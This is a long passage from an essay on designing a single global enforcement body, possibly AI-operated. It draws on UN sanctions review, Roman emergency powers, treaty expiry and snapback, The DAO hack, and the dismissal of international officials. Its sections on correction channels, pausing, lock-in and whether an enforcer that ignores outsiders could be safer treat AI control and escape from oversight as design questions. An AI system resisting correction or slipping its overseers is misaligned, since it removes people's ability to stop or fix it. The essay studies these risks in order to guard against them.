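Richard Malanjum, a former Malaysian judge, held the post when he wrote that report. The United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024) reappointed him until February 2027, but in March 2025 he announced that he would leave that October. In his last spring report, he wrote that a shortage of money at the UN had forced him to cancel an interview with a petitioner, which he could hold only after the committee extended the deadline by two months. He also wrote that slow translation was delaying decisions. The office's mandate expires on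 17 June 2027 unless the Council renews it.

Few people use the office, which had accepted 112 petitions by March 2025. Malanjum suspected that many listed people did not know it existed. The work of Clark and colleagues suggests that others may know about it but expect nothing from it.

The Ombudsperson serves only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. When the Council strengthened the office in 2011, it moved the Taliban to a separate list that the office does not cover. People on that list, or on the lists for countries such as North Korea and Libya, must use an administrative office called the Focal Point. For the Taliban list, the Focal Point first sends a request to the governments that proposed the name, according to the Insurance Commission of The Bahamas. The Council widened the Focal Point's role in 2024 but left the decisions with the committees. Nobody could have sent Al-Dulimi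 to an Ombudsperson either, because his list had none.

### Why the Council gave way

The Security Council ignored years of criticism from human rights lawyers, then changed its procedure twice within three years of the first *Kadi* judgment. It has no banks or border guards, so it relies on governments and banks to carry out its sanctions. In that 2008 judgment, the European Court of Justice told 27 governments that they could not do so without a hearing. If the EU had stopped freezing assets, listed people could have kept their money in some of the world's largest financial centres.

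Europe's cooperation was very valuable to the Council, so *L* was high in the game. Until 2008, though, refusing was unattractive to European governments because it would have breached the UN Charter and angered the United States. The judgment made refusal believable, because a government whose allies press it to comply can answer that its own judges have ruled and it has no choice.

Pressure from states also contributed to the change. The General Assembly had asked for fair and clear procedures in 2005, Switzerland and several other states had been lobbying for reform, and the Council had created the Focal Point in 2006, before any of these judgments. But the Focal Point was a far smaller concession, and the Council let an outsider assess its listings only after judges threatened to stop the sanctions in Europe.

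The model enforcer could freeze assets through its own systems and would close factories with its own troops. *L* would then be close to zero, and a ruling by the European Court of Justice would not change what the enforcer did. The designer can restore the lever only by making the enforcer depend on its members for things it cannot quickly replace. Monthly deliveries of fuel and spare parts, which guard against mutiny, can also support a remedy.

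However, one member withholding supplies is not enough to make the enforcer comply. Suppose the enforcer gains 1 by ignoring a ruling and loses 0.15 for each of its ten regional supplier blocs that stops deliveries. It would still ignore the ruling if six blocs stopped, losing 0.9, and would comply only when a seventh did. Each bloc might wait for the others to act first, so the charter could require all members to halt supplies automatically if the enforcer disobeys a final judgment. It could also state that refusing to cooperate is lawful only after such a judgment, since a violator's allies would otherwise refuse in order to protect it.

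### Inspection has grown faster than the right to object

Arms control suggests that states will not write strong remedies into a charter unless pushed. In July 2026 a team at an AI safety hackathon scored 128 arms-control agreements from the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden on access (the authority to inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and compliance) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Two-party agreements tended to have intrusive inspections and heavy duties. Agreements with many parties allowed more consultation but gave weaker powers to inspect.

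The result is suggestive, but it came from a short hackathon, and the scores depend on the coders' judgment. The scores also measure what a text provides, not whether anyone used it or whom it affected. The team gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. Its clauses look mild, yet it requires inspections of states without nuclear weapons and exempts the arsenals of the five states it recognises as having them.

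Recourse may lag behind inspection in arms-control treaties because parties to most of them can withdraw, and so have less need of a procedure for objecting. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it thought the terms discriminatory, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and both built nuclear weapons. A single enforcer exists to prevent states from staying out or leaving to build such weapons. A designer who copied the balance of existing treaties would therefore give states the inspections and burdens while removing the exit that had made up for the missing recourse.

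### Choices for a remedy

The table compares the two procedures that Kadi used.

| Choice | The Ombudsperson | The EU's courts |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Anyone on the al-Qaida list | Anyone whom the measure directly concerns |
| Does the measure stop meanwhile? | No | Only if a judge orders it |
| Secret evidence | The Ombudsperson sees what governments choose to share | The authority cannot rely on what it withholds from the judges |
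| Effect of the decision | A recommendation that is hard to reject | Binding, but only inside the EU |

**Who may complain.** The model enforcer should hear complaints from states, companies and individuals. If only governments could complain, as at the International Court of Justice, Kadi's chances would have depended on Saudi diplomats, and a dissident would need help from the government that persecutes him. Relatives and lawyers should be able to act for someone they cannot reach. In one recent case the Ombudsperson could not safely speak to the petitioner, so he interviewed a family member and a lawyer who had filed the petition. The enforcer should also have to notify everyone it acts against, in their own language, and pay for a lawyer if they cannot afford one. Of the 112 petitioners to the Ombudsperson, 48 had no lawyer.

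The complaint should go to judges who had no part in the original order. The UN committee decides whether to remove names that it added itself, and officials are usually reluctant to admit that they were wrong. In the model enforcer, a panel of judges would already have ruled that a violation took place, so a second panel, drawn by a separate lot, should hear the challenge.

Suspending an order while a complaint is heard is worthwhile when *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, where *p* is the chance that the order is mistaken, *W* is the harm done by wrongly carrying it out, and *D* is the harm from delaying a justified one. Automatically suspending every order would let any violator delay enforcement by complaining, but if orders were never suspended, a factory owner could win her case after the enforcer had already bombed the factory.

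Suppose the order to strike a plant has a one in ten chance of being mistaken, and a strike would kill 400 people. If the order is right and a month's delay adds a 1 per cent chance that a weapon will kill a million, then *D* is 10,000. The left side is 40 and the right side is 9,000, so the strike should go ahead. But if inspectors have already sealed the plant, a month's delay might add only one chance in a million. *D* then falls to 1, and waiting is better. The enforcer should therefore seal the plant first, hear the case next, and strike only if the seal holds and it wins the case. A seal or an asset freeze can take effect at once, as the European judges accepted, provided that a hearing follows within days.

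Kadi could not answer the accusations against him because he had never seen the evidence. But a right to see all of it would expose informants, and governments would stop supplying intelligence. Britain uses security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, who see the secret evidence and challenge it on the accused person's behalf. They normally cannot discuss it with him afterwards, so they may not learn, for example, that he was in another country on the day in question. The European Court of Human Rights has held that he must at least know enough about the allegations to instruct his advocate.

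The model enforcer could combine special advocates with the rule the Court of Justice applied in 2013, that judges decide only on the evidence placed before them. A government that wants a neighbour's plant closed would then have to let the judges test its informant, which might have exposed Curveball. The rule would sometimes free a real violator because a spy agency preferred to protect its source. This is a serious drawback when a plant is making weapons, so inspectors should look for physical evidence that they can show.

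The Ombudsperson's recommendations worked partly because the Council reversed the default and partly because European courts could intervene. The model enforcer has no such courts behind it, so the second panel's rulings should be binding, and the enforcer's equipment should help enforce them. The key-holders could check the public logs for a suspension and refuse to turn their keys while one is in force. If the enforcer has sealed something, the panel could give the owner a signed release that any inspector must accept.

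A binding ruling should also bring compensation, because a factory that reopens after two years may have lost all its customers. The charter would have to waive in advance the kind of immunity that defeated the claimants from Haiti and Srebrenica, at least for decisions of its own panel. The money should come from a standing fund paid into by all members. If it came out of the inspectorate's budget, inspectors would have a reason to hide mistakes and avoid difficult sites. Members would also see what each wrongful order cost, and governments that ignore reports about the enforcer's conduct may still ask why their contributions have gone up.

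## Writing limits and expiry dates into the charter

A panel of judges can release a factory that the enforcer sealed by mistake, but because it deals with one order at a time, it can do little about an enforcer that grows every year until nobody can make it obey a judgment. The founders can prepare for that danger by limiting the enforcer's size, what it may act on and how long its powers last. Each limit needs somebody, or some machine, to enforce it.

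### What enforces each limit

The figures in this table are invented for the model enforcer.

| Limit | Example | What enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on staff | 20,000 people | Auditors who check the payroll | Contractors and machines can replace staff |
| Cap on money | $10 billion a year | Members, who pay no more than that | An armed body can seize money |
| Cap on force | 200 long-range missiles | Inspectors who count them, and members who supply the parts | Hidden stocks and workshops |
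| Closed list of prohibitions | One banned technology | Judges and key-holders, who reject other cases | A broad reading of the existing ban |
| Expiry date | Powers end after ten years unless members renew them | Everyone who stops obeying, paying and supplying on that day | Routine renewal, or refusal to stop |
| Rule fixed in software | Weapons reject any order dated after the expiry | The computer | Mistakes in the rule, or a new computer |

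Caps work only while someone checks compliance and is willing to act on violations. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks and military aircraft. In the 1920s Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. Allied inspectors left in 1927, and when Hitler announced a much larger army in 1935, the Allies protested but did not use force.

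A cap on staff would do little to limit the enforcer if AI systems did most of its work, so the charter should also cap its weapons and computing power. The cap on military strength is the hardest to set, because the enforcer has to be able to defeat its strongest member, though not all its members together. Suppose the strongest state has 20 units of military strength and all the states together have 100. A cap of 30 would let the enforcer beat any single state, but an alliance with a third of the total could match it. If the states later disarmed until they had only 40 units in total, the same cap would make the enforcer three quarters as strong as all of them combined. The charter should therefore set the cap as a share of the members' strength. A large enough alliance of violators could still defeat the enforcer, which some of its supporters would not accept.

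A closed list of prohibitions needs a body that can block additions, because the council will come across new dangers and want to ban them too. The European Union gives national parliaments a weak form of this role. They have eight weeks to object that a draft EU law deals with something better left to the member states, and if the objections carry a third of the votes, the European Commission has to review its draft. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve of them objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but Rost points out that it cited a lack of support among governments and could legally have gone ahead. Under the model charter, objections from a third of national parliaments should block a new prohibition outright.

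### The Roman dictator's six months

The Roman Republic put a time limit on emergency power. When war or disorder threatened, the Senate advised one of the two consuls, the chief magistrates, to name a dictator, who held command until he had dealt with the problem, or for six months at most. In the traditional story, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once.

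*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) treats the Roman dictatorship as the model for the emergency clauses in many modern constitutions. The dictator did not decide whether there was an emergency or appoint himself. His task was to preserve the constitution, which he had no authority to change.

No court could have removed a Roman dictator who stayed on. Ghibu (2022), in *The Concept of Emergency Powers in The Roman Dictatorship*, attributes dictators' restraint mainly to convention. Rost names three conditions for that restraint: the dictator was not overwhelmingly stronger than everyone else, he belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and he would have suffered for refusing. In the early Republic, his soldiers were citizens who wanted to go home after the campaign, and he returned to a Senate whose members would remember his conduct. *States of Emergency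 in Liberal Democracies* calls the dictatorship "widely cited but ill understood" and argues that formal institutions are only some of the restraints on power in an emergency.

The Romans stopped appointing ordinary dictators after 202 BC. By the next century, generals led long-serving armies whose soldiers relied on their commander for land when they retired. Sulla took Rome with such an army, and in 82 BC he became dictator with no time limit and authority to rewrite the constitution. He resigned voluntarily. Julius Caesar received a ten-year dictatorship in 46 BC and one for life in early 44 BC, and senators murdered him within weeks. The six-month limit had failed because soldiers had come to depend on the dictator instead of the Republic. AI-operated weapons would have no civilian lives to return to when a term ended, so an expiry date for the model enforcer has to work by cutting off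 things the weapons need, such as keys, fuel and spare parts.

Ferejohn and Pasquino contrast the Roman model with a newer one, in which legislatures deal with emergencies by passing ordinary laws that grant temporary powers. Such powers risk becoming permanent. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set an expiry date of 2005 for 16 surveillance provisions. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Congress kept extending the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed during a political dispute.

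An expiry date does not restrain the holder of a power who can renew it. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president extends them. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have extended it every year since. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Donald Trump did in 2019 to keep his emergency on the Mexican border.

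England's Parliament adopted a stronger arrangement in 1689. It passed a law, valid for only a few months, that let the army punish mutiny and desertion, and then renewed it, usually every year, for nearly two centuries. Parliament also voted the soldiers' pay, so a king who tried to rule without it would soon have had an army he could neither pay nor lawfully discipline.

### The reverse veto

Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a new sanction, and can also veto a proposal to lift an existing one that has no end date. In 1993 the legal scholar David Caron called this second use the "reverse veto". A sanction that all five permanent members once accepted therefore continues until all five agree to stop it.

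The Council's August 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no end date. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease them, but the United States and Britain did not. The main sanctions lasted until May 2003, after the American-led invasion.

Suppose that each of the Council's five permanent members independently has a one in five chance of disagreeing with the rest. If a sanction has no end date, the chance that at least one member vetoes lifting it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If it expires unless the Council renews it, there is the same chance that at least one member vetoes its renewal. The members and their vetoes are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the sanction continues or ends by default when they fail to agree.

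Caron proposed that the Council include an easier way to end a measure in the resolution that imposes it. The Council has also used end dates. In May 2000 it imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, then let it lapse.

The model enforcer's council has no vetoes, but it could still have a mild form of the problem. If lifting a seal on a factory takes nine votes, seven members can keep the factory closed even if eight want it open. If the seal ends each year unless nine members renew it, seven members can reopen the factory by refusing to renew the seal, which helps a violator with friends on the council. The charter could instead have seals expire unless the judges find, on fresh evidence, that the danger continues.

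### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the reverse veto for a new purpose. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without a Russian or Chinese veto. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes the procedure, known as snapback, which the Council adopted in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*.

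1. A party to the deal that believes Iran is seriously breaking it takes the matter to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If that fails, the party can notify the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. The Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must.
4. Unless that resolution passes before the 30 days are up, the old sanctions return without any further vote.

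A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can therefore veto the resolution to keep them lifted, and a veto by Russia or China would only bring them back. France, Germany and Britain started the process on 28 August 2025, before their right to do so was due to end on 18 October and early enough that the process would finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. On 19 September the resolution got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, so it would have failed even without vetoes. Russia and China then sought a six-month delay, covered in Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), but that also failed. According to a United Nations transcript, Britain told the Council in 2026 that the process had finished on 28 September 2025 and that six resolutions were back in force.

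The procedure formally restored the sanctions but not their monitors. Russia objected that the three governments had skipped the first step, and now says that the whole arrangement expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu Agency. The committee that oversees the sanctions has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes, but its panel of experts does. Nichols reports that the panel had no members for its entire first year because the Council can appoint the experts only by consensus. The draft that Russia and China vetoed in September 2026 would have extended the panel's mandate for another year, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026).

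As with North Korea, the sanctions on Iran outlived the experts' mandate because only the mandate had an end date. The model charter should end the enforcer's power to use force on the day its outside inspectors lose their mandate. It could also use the snapback in reverse. Forty members from at least four regions could start a 60-day clock, and the power to strike would lapse unless a majority of all members voted to keep it. Letting a single member start the clock would be too generous to violators. The charter should also have judges rule on whether the clock has started properly, since nobody settled that question in Iran's case. The United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and most of the Council ignored it.

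### How often members should renew the enforcer

Frequent renewals give members more chances to remove a captured enforcer, but also more chances to lose a good one by accident. Suppose a faction has a 1 per cent chance of capturing the enforcer in any year, and each renewal replaces a captured enforcer with a clean one half the time.

With ten-year terms, the risk that the enforcer is captured settles into a cycle. It is about 8.7 per cent just after a renewal and rises over the next ten years to 1 − 0.9127 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 17.5 per cent, before the next renewal halves it. It averages about 13 per cent. Without renewals, the risk is 63 per cent after one century and 95 per cent after three.

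Suppose also that each renewal has a 2 per cent chance of failing for a bad reason, such as a quarrel over money, so that the enforcer lapses.

| Length of term | Share of the time that the enforcer is captured | Chance of at least one lapse in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5% | 87% |
| 5 years | 7% | 33% |
| 10 years | 13% | 18% |
| 20 years | 23% | 10% |
| No renewal | Nearly 100% in the end | 0% |

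Moving from ten-year to five-year terms prevents about six years of capture per century and adds 0.2 lapses on average. The change is worthwhile if one lapse does less harm than about 30 years under a captured enforcer. One-year terms are better than five-year terms only if a lapse does less harm than three or four years of capture. These comparisons assume that the members rebuild the enforcer soon after a lapse. Even a short gap could be disastrous when 190 states might each build the weapon.

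The figures also assume that the 1 per cent risk never changes, that captors do not cause or prevent lapses, and that an enforcer that loses the vote gives up power. The most doubtful assumption is that a renewal is as likely to remove an old faction as a new one. A faction that survives one vote has years to bribe voters and appoint its own people. If surviving a single renewal made it permanent, the chance of permanent capture within a century would be about 39 per cent with either five-year or ten-year terms. Shorter terms would then hardly help, because each faction would face only one vote that could remove it. Spending money on closer scrutiny before that vote, including published auditors' reports, would do more good than holding extra votes.

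Members can also make lapses rarer by voting two years before the expiry date, which leaves time for a second vote if the first fails. If the two votes were independent, the risk of a lapse would fall from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent, but the dispute that blocked the first vote might well block the second. The powers could also end in stages, with the power to strike expiring first and inspections continuing for another two years. The whole membership should hold the vote, because a faction that has captured the enforcer probably controls the council already.

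### When a rule fixed in code is wrong

Software can enforce an expiry date without anybody's cooperation, but it enforces mistakes the same way, as investors in a fund called The DAO discovered in 2016. The fund ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared ledger and runs programs that nobody is supposed to be able to alter. Investors put in about $150 million worth of ether, the network's currency, and could vote on how to spend it. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

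Investors could leave the fund by withdrawing their shares. The DAO's program checked an investor's balance, sent the money, and only then reduced the balance to zero. On 17 June an attacker used a program that made a new withdrawal request each time money arrived, before The DAO's program had recorded the payment, and so collected the same balance repeatedly. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million. Five days earlier, one of The DAO's creators had written that this kind of flaw put none of the fund's money at risk.

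The fund's rules kept withdrawn ether in a new fund for several weeks before anyone could spend it. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a "hard fork", a change to the software that rewrote the ledger so that investors could get their money back. Most of the network adopted it on 20 July. A minority thought nobody should ever rewrite the ledger and kept running the old version, now known as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether.

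In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a shared program that hundreds of Ethereum wallets relied on, freezing about 514,000 ether, then worth more than $150 million. The code contained no procedure for correcting the mistake, so recovery depended on whether enough people wanted to intervene. The network did not fork to restore the funds, and the owners never got their money back.

Ethereum could split because two versions of a ledger can exist side by side, but two versions of a single enforcer would be rival armies. The charter must therefore say in advance how to repair the enforcer's software. The 90-day notice before any new version takes effect would give members time to spot a mistake, as the delay on withdrawals did for The DAO's investors. A faulty clock might also disarm the enforcer during a crisis. The charter could let members override an expiry for 30 days by a two-thirds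 vote, but only once, or the override would become another emergency power that is renewed indefinitely.

### A charter that could outlast its authors' reasons

Institutions usually change because their founders die, their successors think differently, or rivals overthrow them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work people can do, could remove all three causes.

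Founders could record their aims in great detail, even as an AI system that later officials could consult about new cases. Storing many copies in different places would protect the record from damage. If each of seven copies has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a particular clause, and the errors are independent, the chance that most are wrong is about one in three million. AI staff do not age, and the institution could reset any that drifted from the stored version. If the institution also had more force than anyone else, no rival could overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

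Their argument requires AI systems that reliably hold the aims their developers intended, which developers cannot yet guarantee. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists very long-lasting societies among the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century and calls his account "pretty hand-wavy". The 2022 report is far more detailed. Even a perfect copy of the founders' aims may give poor answers in a world they never imagined. But the argument would still matter if a single enforcer lasted a few centuries rather than a million years, because even that is longer than almost any written constitution has lasted.

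The same stability would preserve the charter's mistakes. A bad clause with a 2 per cent chance of correction each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI staff guard the text so well that the chance falls to 0.01 per cent, the average rises to 10,000 years.

The American constitution of 1787 protected three of its own provisions from amendment. Two of them, one on direct taxes and one that stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people, were protected only until 1808. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The third provision guarantees each state equal votes in the Senate unless it agrees to give them up. This protection has no end date, and Wyoming still has as many senators as California.

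Renewal would still be useful if AI made capture very unlikely, because the charter itself might contain mistakes. Suppose AI cut the yearly risk of capture to 0.01 per cent, or about 1 per cent over a century, but there was a 20 per cent chance that the charter contained a serious flaw from the beginning. If each renewal corrected such a flaw half the time, the chance that it remained after five renewals would be about 0.6 per cent. Without renewals, it would still be 20 per cent. People and their governments should cast the votes, because AI systems that faithfully hold the founders' aims would probably vote to keep the founders' mistakes.

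## Correcting or removing the enforcer

A vote every ten years lets members end the enforcer's powers. If something goes wrong between votes, they need a correction channel, a procedure by which outsiders can change, pause or shut down the enforcer at any time. Outsiders can correct the enforcer only if it obeys orders to change or stop, but then whoever controls those orders controls the enforcer.

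Suppose, with invented figures, that over a century the enforcer has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong by itself, and a faction has a 5 per cent chance of capturing the channel outsiders use to correct it. An enforcer that ignores outsiders has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong and staying wrong. One that always obeys them gets repaired, but has a 5 per cent chance of ending up working for the faction. If the faction's chance were 15 per cent, the enforcer that ignores outsiders would be safer. A designer can make the channel harder to capture and limit what a faction could do with it.

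### Making the channel less dangerous

If the correction channel carries only orders that pause the enforcer or narrow its powers, a faction that captures the channel can disarm the enforcer but can't aim it at anyone. Disarming it would still help a violator, though. An order to stop operating on one bloc's territory, for example, would let that bloc build the banned technology while the enforcer went on policing its rivals. Narrowing orders should therefore apply to every member alike. Some repairs also require orders that widen the enforcer's powers, such as extending its detection software to recognize a new type of plant.

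Delaying orders to the enforcer gives other members time to notice a bad one before it takes effect, but it also leaves a misbehaving enforcer running in the meantime. Orders to stop the enforcer should therefore take effect at once, while orders to change it should wait, as new software already does for 90 days under the model charter. A faction would then try to avoid the delay, most likely by declaring an emergency.

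Different people could hold the power to pause the enforcer and the power to redirect it. Suppose any two of seven people can pause it, while six of seven others must agree to redirect it. Each person independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt.

| Power | Chance that corrupt holders can use it | Chance that corrupt holders can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing (2 of 7) | 15% | About 1 in 156,000 |
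| Redirecting (6 of 7) | About 1 in 156,000 | 15% |

Honest holders can almost always stop the enforcer, and corrupt holders can almost never direct it. However, there will be a fair number of wrongful pauses, and two people can obstruct repairs. Two corrupt holders could also pause the enforcer and demand a favour for lifting the pause. A pause should therefore end automatically after 30 days, nobody should be able to join more than one a year, and only a majority of all members should be able to extend one.

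A pause still depends on the enforcer obeying it. The enforcer has less choice if its heavy weapons need a newly signed permission every day, because the keyholders can then disable them by not signing. Like threshold keys, this safeguard fails if the enforcer can build weapons without the locks.

### A removal that served one government

Members may prefer to keep the institution and dismiss its head. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) did this in 2002, when it dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, under the American pressure described earlier. Its members had reappointed him by acclamation in 2000 for a term that ran to May 2005. The United States accused him of poor financial management and of destroying staff morale, among other things. Bustani has said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have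 sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was building its case for war.

On 21 March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's executive council to call on the director-general, José Bustani, to resign. Seventeen members voted for the motion, five voted against and 18 abstained, leaving it well short of the required two-thirds majority. At the request of the United States, all the member states then met in a special session, and on 22 April they dismissed him with immediate effect, citing only a "lack of confidence".

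Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that no tribunal could review his dismissal because it was a political decision by the organisation's highest organ. In *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003, the judges held that ending an official's term early is an administrative decision "even if it is based on political considerations". They wrote that if the states that appoint the head of an organisation could dismiss him at will, officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change. They held that only grave misconduct might justify early removal, and only after the official had defended himself before an independent and impartial body. The tribunal ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani's salary for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros in moral damages. He did not ask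 for his job back, which his successor had by then held for about a year.

### A removal that took more than two years

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. In May 2024 a third party told the court's internal investigators of allegations that the prosecutor, Karim Khan, had harassed a woman on his staff. The investigators closed the matter because she declined to make a formal complaint. The allegations became public that October, and Khan has denied them throughout.

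*Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), by the human rights federation FIDH and five other groups, describes what happened next. The Assembly of States Parties, made up of the Court's 125 members, brought in UN investigators. Khan went on leave in May 2025, and the investigators reported that December. Their report is confidential, but according to the press it found evidence of non-consensual sexual contact with a junior employee and of retaliation against two colleagues who had reported her account.

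The Assembly's Bureau, a committee of 21 states, had asked three outside judges whether the findings amounted to misconduct in law. According to leaked accounts, they advised in March 2026 that the findings did not establish misconduct beyond reasonable doubt. The Bureau voted 15 to 4 to continue anyway, according to Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer who practises at the Court. It suspended Khan on 8 June. On 24 July the Assembly found that he had committed serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty, and removed him by secret ballot. He was the first ICC prosecutor to be removed. The vote was reportedly 82 to 13, with 15 abstentions (Mwende, 2026, *ASP to grapple with choice of new ICC prosecutor*).

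Lawyers disagree about whether the Assembly followed its own rules, which it rewrote in December 2025 while the case was under way. Laucci argues that the Bureau could overrule the three judges only if they had found some misconduct. FIDH reads another new rule as letting the Bureau recommend removal even if the judges had found none. Khan's lawyer said Khan could not make submissions and was shut out of the session, according to JURIST's *International Criminal Court votes to remove Chief prosecutor following sexual misconduct allegations* (2026). The Assembly's president said members had considered Khan's submissions to the judges and the Bureau, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*.

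The case also had a political side. In 2024 Khan had sought an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the United States later imposed sanctions on Khan. Schabas (2026), in *Lessons from the Karim Khan Affair and Proposals for Reform*, thinks that anger over the warrant surely affected how some governments in the Bureau decided. FIDH knows of no public evidence that the staff who reported him were part of a plot. These views are compatible, since governments can vote on a genuine complaint for political reasons. The overseers also came under pressure. According to press reports, private intelligence firms in London collected information on the complainant, her family and the Assembly's president.

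Khan's two deputies now run the office, and the warrants he obtained remain in force because only judges can withdraw them. Hiru News reported that members were not expected to elect a successor before the new year. Khan may go to the tribunal that Bustani used, but scholars whom Mwende quotes doubt that it can review a vote by a treaty's whole membership to remove an elected official. The Bustani judgment helps Khan on that point, because the OPCW made much the same argument and lost. He would find it harder to claim, as Bustani did, that he was removed without any procedure.

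### What the two removals suggest

| | OPCW, 2002 | ICC, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ground | Lack of confidence | Serious misconduct and serious breach of duty |
| Who examined the facts first | Nobody independent | UN investigators, then three judges whose advice the states reportedly rejected |
| Votes for removal | 48 of about 145 members | 82 of 125 members |
| Time taken | 32 days from the first motion | Almost 27 months from the first report |

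The OPCW's members acted quickly because they did so without holding an inquiry, and one large contributor got what it wanted. The ICC's members held an inquiry, and the prosecutor stayed at work for a year after the first report.

Changing the majority required for removal would not solve both problems. Removing an ICC prosecutor takes a majority of all members. Under that rule, the OPCW would have needed about 73 votes to remove Bustani, and he would have kept his post. Removing an ICC judge takes two thirds of all members, as well as a recommendation from two thirds of the other judges. Under that rule, the Assembly would have needed 84 votes to remove Khan, two more than it cast.

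Schabas proposes that judges establish the facts first, and that states vote only if the judges find serious misconduct. Government delegates follow instructions from their capitals, he writes, so they should not be trusted to weigh evidence. The model charter could adopt this and also let a panel of judges suspend the head of the inspectorate or the arm on full pay within days, on credible evidence. The panel would then have six months to reach findings. A deputy from another bloc would take over meanwhile, and members could not appoint a permanent successor until any appeal had ended. A false accusation could still keep an honest official out of office for six months.

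Schabas also wants several prosecutors to take the Court's major decisions by majority vote, because a single prosecutor has so much discretion that a compromised one endangers the whole institution. The same reasoning favours putting a small board, rather than a single commander, in charge of the enforcement arm. Outsiders would gain less by forcing out any one member, and the arm could keep working normally while a member was suspended.

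### ICANN's powers over its own board

Members may also need to remove an entire leadership, or take the work away from the organisation. ICANN, the internet body whose staff need outside key-holders to use the root key, has written rules for both. Until 2016 it ran the root of the naming system under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which could in principle have given the contract to someone else. When the contract ended on 1 October 2016, new bylaws gave the power of correction to an "empowered community" of five groups:

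- the organisation that represents the regional registries of internet addresses;
- the managers of country domains such as .uk;
- the companies and other interests concerned with generic domains such as .com;
- a committee that speaks for ordinary internet users;
- a committee of governments.

The community is a legal entity under California law, so it can go to court if ICANN ignores it, for example when it objects to the yearly budget.

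1. Anyone can ask one of the five groups to petition against the budget, on the basis of an issue that people raised when ICANN consulted the public. The group has 21 days from the board's notice to adopt the petition.
2. It then has seven days to win the support of a second group.
3. The community can hold a public forum, where the board can explain itself, during the next 21 days.
4. The groups vote within a further 21 days. The budget falls if at least four of them support rejection and no more than one objects.

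The whole procedure takes at most ten weeks. If the community rejects a budget, ICANN runs on a caretaker budget, so the DNS root keeps working during the dispute.

Recalling the board follows similar steps, but the petitioning group needs the support of two other groups before a forum is held. The final vote again requires four groups in favour and no more than one against. Every director leaves except the president, whose job includes a board seat, and an interim board takes over while the groups choose successors.

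If each group independently has a 10 per cent chance of being under the board's influence, there is about an 8 per cent chance that at least two are, which would be enough to save a bad board. The chance that a faction controls four groups, enough to remove a good board, is about 0.05 per cent. Saving a board may be easier than this suggests, because the government committee works by consensus, and if its members cannot agree, the other four groups must all support removal.

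Individuals and companies can use an independent review instead. Anyone materially harmed by an ICANN decision can ask a panel of three arbitrators to rule on whether the decision broke the bylaws. The bylaws make the ruling binding, and courts can enforce it.

The bylaws also let the community transfer the job of maintaining the root's records from Public Technical Identifiers, an ICANN affiliate, to another operator. A review team examines the affiliate's performance at least every five years, and a special review can start if the affiliate fails to fix serious problems. If the special review recommends it, the councils of the two domain-name groups can set up a working group on separation, which may propose a new operator. Both councils must approve the proposal by large majorities, and the board must accept it. The community can reject the board's decision.

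Some of these powers have been used. In 2017 the community approved its first change to the protected part of the bylaws, a minor one about which board committee handles complaints. In 2021 a review panel ruled that ICANN had broken its bylaws in a dispute over the .web domain by leaving a rival bidder's complaint undecided for years. But the case took two and a half years, and the panel sent the complaint back to the board. The first regular review of the root functions found no reason to move them. In its first nine years with these powers, the community did not reject a budget or recall the board.

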